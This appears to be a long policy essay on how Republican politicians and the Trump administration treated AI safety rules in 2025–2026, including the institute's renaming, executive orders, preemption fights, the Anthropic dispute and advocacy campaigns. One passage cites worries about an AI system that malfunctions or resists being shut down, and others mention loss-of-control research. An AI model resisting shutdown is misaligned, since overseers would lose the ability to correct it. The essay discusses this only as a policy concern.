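Observers disagreed about what the institute's new name meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in treating the institute's survival as settled. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, thought the name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards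 speed and competition. The institute's duties mostly support MacKenzie's reading, although Lutnick's own words support Carvao's. Even on Carvao's reading, the dispute was over how cautious to be and had little to do with equity.

### What the Action Plan kept

Trump's advisers published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It makes recommendations to agencies and does not itself bind companies. Its introduction sets out three principles. The first is about workers, the second is that AI must be free from ideological bias, and the third is that the government must prevent the misuse or theft of advanced AI and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

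To satisfy the second principle, they told NIST to delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Whoever drafted the instruction apparently relied on the framework's reputation, which is some evidence that Republicans associated NIST's work with things it didn't contain.

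Despite that reputation, the advisers gave NIST more work on frontier risks. The later parts of the plan, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), have CAISI test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The advisers wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and proposed a military research programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output) and on methods for controlling AI systems. They also recommended keeping Biden's rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but enforcing it instead of relying on voluntary promises.

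Legal researchers at LawAI welcomed the sections on interpretability, testing and CAISI, and said that giving the government the staff and powers to guard against frontier risks should be a priority for both parties. But the advisers did not bring back the duty to report large training runs. They praised Trump for revoking the Biden order because the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a complaint about regulatory burden.

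| Biden-era policy | Kind | Compulsory for AI companies? | Position after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Frontier safety | Yes | Gone, with no replacement |
| Government tests of new models | Frontier safety | No | Kept, at CAISI |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Frontier safety | No, it applied to research grantees | Kept, with a call for stricter enforcement |
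| Section 7 and related guidance on hiring, housing and benefits | Equity | Mostly not | Gone, with no replacement |
| Diversity language in NIST's framework | Equity | No | The plan tells NIST to delete it |

Trump's administration dropped equity provisions even when they were voluntary, such as the guidance in Section 7, so it was not objecting only to compulsion. It also dropped frontier-safety rules when they were compulsory for AI companies. One of these was the reporting duty, which contained nothing about bias and should have returned if equity had been the only objection. The administration therefore had at least two separate objections, and equity was probably not the reason it removed the reporting duty.

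This pattern is also evidence against spillover, at least among the people who wrote the plan. They disliked equity provisions as much as any group in American politics. The AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety" from its name, but they still gave it a long list of jobs.

### A separate order for "woke AI"

On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and developers must not build in "ideological dogmas such as DEI". A vendor can meet the second requirement partly by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind its model, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in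 the private market.

He gave three examples of the problem. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, another had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third had said that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three concern how companies trained their products, and none comes from Section 7, which by then had been out of force for six months.

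In his order, Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using the language of people who worry about extinction, but he didn't mention those people, CAISI or the testing of dangerous models. Cruz had linked DEI to AI safety in 2024. Trump's order didn't, and dealt only with chatbots' politics. On the same day, his advisers recommended more tests for weapons risks, so the White House evidently distinguished safety testing from DEI.

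### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Another test of Republican opinion came in May 2025, when the House passed Trump's main budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a clause to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The clause would have blocked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination along with any state law on catastrophic risk. A Republican whose main worry about AI rules was equity had a good reason to support it.

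Many Republicans fought the ban instead, as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Georgia congresswoman, had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban, which she later called a violation of states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They praised Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, had just helped pass a law on AI and children that the ban would have undone. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, objected to letting "tech bros" go without rules for a decade.

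In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled against the ban. Cruz, who strongly backed it, agreed with Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and add some exemptions, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed deleting the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July.

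The vote count exaggerates the revolt. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had by then realised the ban lacked the votes, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Republicans had 53 senators and the vice president to break a tie, so four rebels were enough to defeat the clause if every Democrat opposed it. Woolf also sought out conservative critics of AI, so the people he quotes aren't a representative sample of the party.

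These Republicans defended the states, children and ordinary people against technology companies, and accepted that Colorado's law would survive as a result. They may not have liked the law, and Paxton wanted Texas to keep regulating lightly. Still, their reasons suggest that a discrimination law in one state had not turned them against AI rules in general.

Some of the critics also worried about the most advanced AI, for religious reasons. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and has written for *The Federalist*, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. In 2024, *The Federalist* had mocked the fear of extinction from AI as science fiction. Allen came to a similar fear without the influence of effective altruism or the Biden White House, and dislike of equity did not keep him from it.

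None of this produced a frontier-safety rule in the United States. The senators had stopped Congress from forbidding such rules, which is easier to agree on than what a rule should require.

### Colorado in the December order

In late 2025 Congress again tried and failed to block state AI laws. Lawmakers of both parties and some governors had objected, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order with the same aim.

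*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes three complaints about state AI laws: they create 50 different sets of rules, which is hardest on start-ups; they increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into models; and they sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders. It names only Colorado's law, which, according to the text, "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

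An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and he asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

The complaint about bias supports a legal argument against state AI laws. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state required a model to produce false answers, a company that complied would be deceiving people, so the federal ban might override the state's requirement. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when this would apply. The argument could work only against laws that change a model's output, and it is doubtful even for Colorado's law, which mainly covered decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

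Trump also gave federal agencies ways to act against state laws that make AI developers publish safety plans. He told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information, and he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely heavily on disclosure. Trump also wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. He left room for other exemptions but did not list laws on catastrophic risk.

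So a state gained no protection by keeping equity out of its safety law. The July revolt better explains the exemption for children, since Republicans like Paxton had cited children as their reason for resisting.

Trump would probably have wanted preemption even if Colorado had never passed an AI law. In this order, he gave the cost of 50 sets of rules as his first complaint, and Congress had already tried twice to ban state AI laws. But the order still gives the coupling argument some support. Trump attacked all state AI laws together and used Colorado's discrimination law to make the attack persuasive, so that law may have put California's safety law at risk. In that case, Trump himself coupled equity with safety by grouping laws from different states.

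### Anthropic becomes "woke"

The clearest use of the label against a safety-minded company came in February 2026. The armed forces were using Anthropic's model Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it a deadline to drop those limits. Chief executive Dario Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

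On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and its leaders left-wing "nut jobs" in posts quoted by Gizmodo (*Trump threatens criminal consequences for Anthropic over AI safety guard fight*) and Combs (*Pentagon declares Anthropic AI 'supply chain risk to national security'*, 2026). Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep military contractors from working with it.

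The dispute did not involve equity. Trump's order of the previous July had defined DEI in AI as distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating who appears in images, and similar practices. Refusing to help with surveillance is unlike any of these. *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reprints Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

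The courts treated the dispute in similar terms. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering its options. The judges weighed retaliation, contracts and control over a weapon, and neither ruling relied on the word "woke".

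One reading is that this was lasting spillover, and that Republicans still associated AI safety with progressive politics after every equity provision behind that association was gone. On this view, they had heard for two years that AI safety was a progressive project, so they called a company known for safety "woke" when it refused an order. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of promoting woke AI in October 2025.

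The other reading is that the label "woke" never depended on equity provisions. Trump uses it for many people who annoy him, and in 2023 he used it to explain why the American women's soccer team had lost a penalty shoot-out at the World Cup. He therefore doesn't need a section on civil rights to call a defence contractor woke.

The two readings differ on whether companies that do safety work but don't quarrel with Trump would also be called woke. They should be if safety itself had come to seem woke. The administration's apparently friendly review of OpenAI's Astra model favours the second reading, but only a little, because OpenAI also had better connections in the White House. And although Trump's posts don't prove that he associated safety with wokeness, many officials could still make that association. The episode does show that a company can be called woke even when it has no equity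 provisions to defend.

### A frontier order without equity provisions

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models with no equity provisions. Anyone who thought AI safety rules were a collateral loss in the fight over equity would have expected such an order much earlier.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A clause states that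 this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Biden required companies to report on their training runs, test results and security, whereas taking part under Trump's order is voluntary. Trump's order is stronger in one respect, because it offers a way for government testers to use the model itself before most other people do. The new tests cover only one danger, and the order contains no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

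The bargaining over the text was about time and cost. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days of access, and that some in industry had pushed for 14. Little else changed, and Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

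House Republicans presented AI as a security issue. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) warns of systems that can find unknown software flaws on their own and carry out complex attacks "with minimal human input", a warning that a safety researcher might have given in 2023. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, the problem definition had changed to one that Republicans were comfortable with.

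Not all conservatives approved of the order. In Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the engineer Stephen Pimentel objected that the tests, the criteria and the threshold were all secret, and that the order moved decisions from NIST's open process to the NSA. He called it "regulation's more exclusive cousin". Free-market groups had made the same complaint about government power against Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, and Pimentel made it about an order with no equity provisions. But Pimentel also recalls the declared reason for revoking the Biden order as "ideological contamination", so at least one conservative writer thought equity had been central.

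The order partly supports the coupling argument, since a Republican president approved government testing of frontier models once it came without equity provisions. But the order came more than 16 months after the revocation, and equity language had been gone from federal AI policy for most of that time. If its removal had been the deciding factor, Trump could have signed such an order in 2025. More recently, models had become good at breaking into computer systems, which explains both the timing and the order's narrow focus on hacking.

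### September 2026

By September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were publicly asking for the AI race to be slowed or better controlled. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump responded in Ireland on 13 September by blaming "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added, "Whoever wins AI wins."

He didn't call the warnings woke, at least in these remarks, although they came from people at the centre of AI safety, including Amodei. Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, replied that companies that thought the race was too fast could slow themselves down. Investors allied with Trump saw the warnings as a ploy by the largest companies to get rules that favoured them. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium and said Congress shouldn't rush into rules it didn't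 understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet first.

When Trump refused, federal equity provisions were already gone, and several of the largest developers, whose opposition had helped sink past safety bills, were asking for restraint. Equity language and developer opposition do not easily explain his refusal. The remaining explanations are the race with China, a general dislike of regulation, and investors who still opposed limits. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, describes him as heading for a fight with both industry leaders and Congress.

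Other Republicans were more willing. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Hawley was investigating the "existential risk" from AI. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said a warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

Thune and Klobuchar's plan comes closest to the missing half of the experiment, because it is a compulsory federal rule about catastrophe with a Republican leader behind it. Thune had already called for "basic rules of the road" in 2024, while the Biden order was in force, which weakens the explanation a defender of the coupling argument would give, that he could support the plan because it had no section on bias. Hawley had proposed licences for advanced AI with a Democratic colleague in September 2023, before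 Biden signed the order. Neither man needed the equity language removed before he would support AI rules. Rogers did change his mind, citing a new warning.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on their own draft. Their cooperation is further evidence that Republicans had not rejected AI rules altogether. Federal negotiations like theirs faced a different obstacle, preemption, which had already led safety groups to reject the draft that would have strengthened CAISI.

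### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates in both parties campaigned on jobs, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how Republican voters feel about equity provisions or frontier safety.

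The new majority makes a more direct test possible, because it could pass a narrow bill on catastrophic risk or one that also includes the protections against discrimination that many Democrats want. Republican votes on two such bills would provide a comparison that New York and California did not. Trump's decisions would be less informative because he has given reasons to veto both. Before the election, Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was unlikely until early 2029, whichever party won.

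### Why this is only a rough test

Other things changed around the time the equity language was removed. AI models became far more capable between January 2025 and the end of 2026, which gave Republicans a stronger reason to want testing, regardless of what the Biden order had contained. The president's party also changed, so a Republican who disliked federal testing under Biden and accepted it under Trump may have been following a party cue.

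There were also new incidents, most of them unrelated to the discrimination or weapons that the two sides of this argument had in mind. In September 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, testified to Congress. Woolf describes a wave of state proposals about children and chatbots in the same period. Such cases drew conservatives towards regulating AI companies. Meanwhile the industry's super PACs gave politicians a new reason to avoid the subject. The incidents should have made safety rules easier to pass and the super PACs' money should have made them harder, so the modest progress of 2025 and 2026 is consistent with dropping equity language having had a large effect or no effect.

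Equity language also disappeared only from policies. Trump kept bringing up equity, with an order that had "Woke AI" in its title, a complaint about Colorado, and his posts about Anthropic. Republican legislators probably heard more about woke AI in 2026 than in 2023, when the federal government still had a policy on AI and equity. If hearing about AI and equity together causes spillover, removing the language from policies did not end that exposure.

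## How safety advocates changed their message

After Trump won the 2024 election, many safety advocates changed how they talked to Republicans, without knowing exactly what had put Republicans off. Some openly disowned the link between AI safety and equity. If that link had caused most of the hostility, Republicans should have become noticeably easier to persuade.

### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

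AE Studio is a technology company that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. During 2024 its staff pitched alignment to Republicans in case Trump won. That November they described how it had gone in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, including their meetings with representatives of the House's AI task force, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers.

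They came closer than most writers to making the whole coupling argument. In their view, the left had "all-too-often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias", and the right might now dismiss all safety work as "woke AI" posturing. They called Harris's remarks on existential risk "DEI-flavored". As evidence of the damage, they cited a recent letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures, which five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. They suspected that Republicans would have signed such a letter six to eight months earlier. That is a guess, and bipartisan letters are probably harder to arrange in an election year.

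In the meetings, they first explained how little anyone understands of models' inner workings, and that models improve as developers make them larger. They then gave examples of poor security at AI labs and warned of Chinese theft. They wanted listeners to see alignment as a hard national security problem, not as an attempt to "make AI woke or regulate away innovation". They reported that listeners were alarmed and began proposing measures themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute.

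If that is accurate, some Republicans wanted to fund the office that Ted Cruz was calling radical, even though its remit still included algorithmic discrimination. But AE Studio's staff were assessing their own work. They don't name anyone who changed a vote, and people who agree to such a meeting are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. They also say lawmakers liked the idea of a huge public programme of unconventional alignment research, the kind of research AE Studio does. They admit this conflict of interest in a footnote.

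AE Studio's staff changed the policy they proposed as well as their tone. They told Republicans that alignment required neither slower progress nor limits on open models, and they favored research funding over restrictive rules. A Republican who had disliked the Biden order only because of its burden on business would also have found this easier to accept, so it is hard to tell from this example whether equity goals were the obstacle. The rewritten bills in Idaho and Texas have the same problem as evidence.

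### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, kept his demands strict but appealed to different values. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staffers. He later published the full text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

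Miller told the audience that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans, would ruin humanity's chances of survival, along with education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate. He warned that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". He wanted the public to treat anyone building superintelligence as a traitor and governments to shut down all development of it worldwide, which would be far more restrictive than the Biden order's reporting duty.

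Miller thought the talk had gone well, citing good questions, interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's podcast. But Allen already considered the project blasphemous, so his interest doesn't show that Miller persuaded anyone, and nobody polled the audience before and after the talk.

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong commenter, had expected to like the talk but thought it demonised much of the AI safety community along with the companies. Miller had listed "Rationalists", the movement around LessWrong, among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala thought sympathetic listeners would discount the people who had worked hardest on the risks. Miller replied that regulation and treaties were not enough, and that stigma was the main power his side had.

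Attacking AI as a leftist project also risks losing Democrats, because a liberal with no opinion on AI who hears the attack might decide to defend the technology. Miller answered that each audience needs arguments that fit its own values, and that he would talk to liberals about inequality. But liberals can also read a speech meant for conservatives once it is online.

Harris had listed catastrophic risk alongside Democrats' other concerns in London, and Miller did roughly the same with Republicans' concerns. If tying catastrophic risk to equity repelled Republicans, tying it to immigration and traditional marriage should repel Democrats in the same way. Probably too few Democrats heard of Miller's talk to test this.

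### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kyle also said that its work wouldn't change. If both statements are true, Kyle was publicizing an existing limit, because the institute had never done much about bias.

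The announcement still upset people who focus on AI ethics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

American advocates saw both appeal and danger in replacing "safety" with "security". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that, for some people, "AI safety" had grown to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. But "security" usually implies an attacker, so a security institute might study terrorists and hackers but neglect an AI system that malfunctions while running a power grid or resists being shut down. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane works.

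It told American policymakers they could copy the British name if they kept both kinds of work. When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute that June, he left loss of control off its list of duties. Advocates who adopted security language may have helped protect weapons testing while making it easier to drop loss of control, the risk many of them fear most. Lutnick may also have left it out for other reasons.

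Even if the word "security" won Republicans over, that would not prove that equity goals had turned them against the word "safety". A reader of Leicht's newsletter quoted an argument that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to us. On this view, governments in a period of rivalry respond only to security. A Republican could prefer "security" for that reason without having associated "safety" with bias audits.

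### Public First Action's Republican campaign

Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the super PACs that support AI safeguards, made the most expensive attempt to reach conservatives. It works with separate super PACs for Republican and Democratic candidates, so it can tailor its message to each party's voters. On 17 July 2026, it announced a $15 million project. *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the project as an effort to increase conservative support for AI safeguards.

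Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a group co-founded by Chris Stewart, a former Republican lawmaker, spent more than $7 million on advertising that supported Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. The group also planned to poll conservatives about AI. Stewart complained that AI companies had told Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation". He was answering the objection about burdens on business, which was also the most common first reason in the Republican texts of 2023 to 2025, and he evidently didn't think he had to begin by denying that guardrails were woke.

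The group used loose criteria to choose which Republicans to support. It promised further ads for a dozen who had backed tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology, and for members who had kept preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. Members could meet either criterion without supporting any testing of frontier models. Hawley had wanted to license advanced AI since 2023, so he was not a convert. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Donalds was also getting help from the other side, with the industry network Leading the Future putting $5 million towards his run for governor of Florida.

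In November, the Democrats backed by Public First won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage lists four defeated Republican House candidates and one prominent winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The winning Democrats included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier-safety bills. Gage concludes that backing Republicans who distrust large technology companies did not work this year.

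The results are very weak evidence about the message, however. Stan reports that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and that most Republicans backed by the industry's network also lost. Many voters may not have heard an AI message. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. An ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for fighting "MAGA", while another ad in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such ads don't show how Republicans respond to arguments about catastrophe.

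Some conservatives were making their own case for AI rules. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups formed the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its launch video accused "the richest companies in history" of paying to prevent safeguards. Gage classes the alliance as pro-AI, which is hard to reconcile with that video or with its spending on Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate who wanted to slow AI down. AE Studio's staff had said that the cause needed genuine conservatives rather than people pretending to be. These groups were genuinely conservative, but they took up AI out of concern for children's safety and distrust of large companies, and it isn't clear that safety advocates' new language influenced them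 much.

### What moved the White House

The Trump administration became more interested in testing frontier models in 2026, and the timing suggests this was because of Mythos rather than advocacy. Mythos, an Anthropic model, had proved very good at exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* gives it as the reason for the change, and reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use the model instead of 50. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) also describes officials as reconsidering their hard line in a "post-Mythos world".

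Earlier conversations with safety advocates may have helped officials understand Mythos when it arrived, but nobody has shown that officials who had met advocates reacted differently from those who hadn't.

*The current bottleneck is political will*, an advocate's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, compared with a handful in early 2023. This is a real change, but talking about a risk is different from voting for a rule, and on a loose definition even Cruz's joke about human extinction would count. AI also improved enormously over the same years, which could explain some of the change. To credit the new messages, one would need to know whether members who heard them changed their views more than similar members who didn't.

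### Leicht's objections to a change of tone

By spring 2025, so many groups were promising to "beat China" and secure American leadership that Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* warned they could lose credibility with both parties.

Republican staffers will notice if a group that spent years promoting strict regulation in left-of-centre language starts calling its project "America First". Before the change, they might have seen its researchers as neutral experts with some interesting ideas. Afterwards they see them as political operators who aren't very skilful, since few AI policy groups employed anyone with roots in Republican politics.

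Leicht also expected trouble with Democrats. To convince Republicans of its loyalty, a group has to give something up, usually Democrats' trust. He thought the most likely outcome was also the worst one, in which a group fails to influence Republicans but sounds right-wing enough that Democrats reject it too. Even if Republicans adopted the group's ideas as their own, the next Democratic administration would want to repeal them, as Trump had repealed most of Biden's AI policy.

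Borrowed language can also help policies that its users oppose. Leicht points out that advocates had talked for months about winning the AI race. The administration then used the same argument to scrap Biden's limits on chip exports, against the advice of most people in frontier AI policy.

He made exceptions for groups whose views did fit, such as those that had long worried about Chinese competition. But he thought that work overlapping with AI ethics did not fit naturally in the Republican coalition, and that its advocates shouldn't pretend it did.

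If Leicht is right, a group known for linking safety with equity can't undo the damage by deleting the equity language, because suspicion of the group would carry over to its next proposal. That would be a kind of spillover, although the group's ties to Biden could cause the same suspicion on their own.

His evidence is mostly his own observation of Washington, and the record since then is mixed. He was right that Republicans might well lose the midterms. But Trump's Action Plan kept weapons testing and interpretability research despite the clumsy appeals he had seen in submissions for it, and Trump's adoption of model testing has not turned Democrats against it. Repeal remains a danger because Trump's frontier order of June 2026 is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, and a Democratic president could revoke it in January 2029.

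### Many organisations instead of one

If one organisation can't convince everyone, several might. In September 2025 Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, advised against a mass movement because other causes, such as bias, discrimination and the environment, would take it over. People on forums had given similar warnings about a second cause. Leicht preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which had paired youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

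By July 2026 the problem looked more urgent to Leicht because employees of AI companies were about to become rich when their firms went public, and many would want to spend money on safety. He feared that all of this money would go to a few organisations with similar tactics. Opponents can easily raise money against one recognisable group, and a politician who dislikes the group's other opinions has no other safety advocates to work with.

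He wanted a wide range of groups and donors instead. A Republican outside the party's mainstream might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology might support a narrow rule for frontier models but avoid anyone who wants to regulate everything. A left-wing populist might eagerly discuss the risks but refuse to meet a group with money from AI labs. The groups could keep arguing about everything except the need for frontier safety.

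Using several messengers differs from teaching one group to talk like Republicans, because each messenger would believe what it was saying. It would also reduce the harm from tying AI safety to equity goals. A civil-rights group could ask for bias audits and a national security group for weapons tests, and a Republican could support one and reject the other.

Leicht acknowledges a reasonable case for the opposite approach of putting the money behind one strategy. Its supporters expect Democrats to drive technology regulation, and argue that no Democrat can build a majority against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion together. He replies that extra money does little in a bitter contest, and would rather spend it on getting more politicians interested. Opponents might still treat separate groups as one, though. Cruz connected RAND, Anthropic and a British research centre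 in a few letters, and he could do the same with a dozen new organisations that share donors.

### Keeping equity groups as allies

The simplest argument for keeping equity groups in the coalition is that Democrats share their goals. Zoe Lofgren, for example, complained that SB 1047 neglected discrimination. Gaining one Republican's support for a safety bill is not worth losing several Democrats, especially with a Democratic Congress about to take over.

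Civil-rights groups also know how to organise, as they did for Colorado's insurance law. The safety community has been weaker at organising. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says its writer knew of almost no major safety organisation that had tried coalition-building, and reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington.

Both sides also have a practical reason to cooperate, since a broad preemption law would cancel state rules of both kinds. Opposition to preemption has already produced unlikely alliances. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that parents' groups, environmentalists, AI safety advocates and others were jointly asking members of Congress to disavow AI super PAC money. Leicht says the alliance against the 2025 ban on state AI laws ranged from people at home in the Democratic Party to people who could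 have edited Breitbart, the right-wing news site. Right-wing populists were evidently willing to work with the others, but the allies only had to agree on what to stop. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports widespread doubt that groups with such different complaints could agree on a common goal.

Leicht's main complaint is that the alliance can't make a deal. *A Coalition For The Future* had supported a "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models and their opponents would get preemption of state laws. That might be a good exchange for someone who cares only about catastrophe, but an equity group would give up its state laws and get nothing back, and child-safety groups and unions would be in much the same position.

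The Trahan-Obernolte draft of June 2026 offered roughly this bargain. Politico (2026) reports that two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, quickly criticised its preemption of state rules, even though states could have resumed regulating advanced AI after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation then ran ads against Lori Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. A leading safety group was again tying AI rules to other issues, this time to pressure a Democrat.

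Leicht liked the draft but concedes it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. He worries more that a legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the alliance on privacy or copyright will now expect attack ads for proposing a compromise.

The groups that refused were betting on a better offer later, and the election has made one more likely. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger bill with narrower preemption in early 2027. On his early count, Democrats may hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. A section on discrimination might barely hurt the bill's chances of overcoming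 a filibuster but greatly hurt its chances of surviving a veto.
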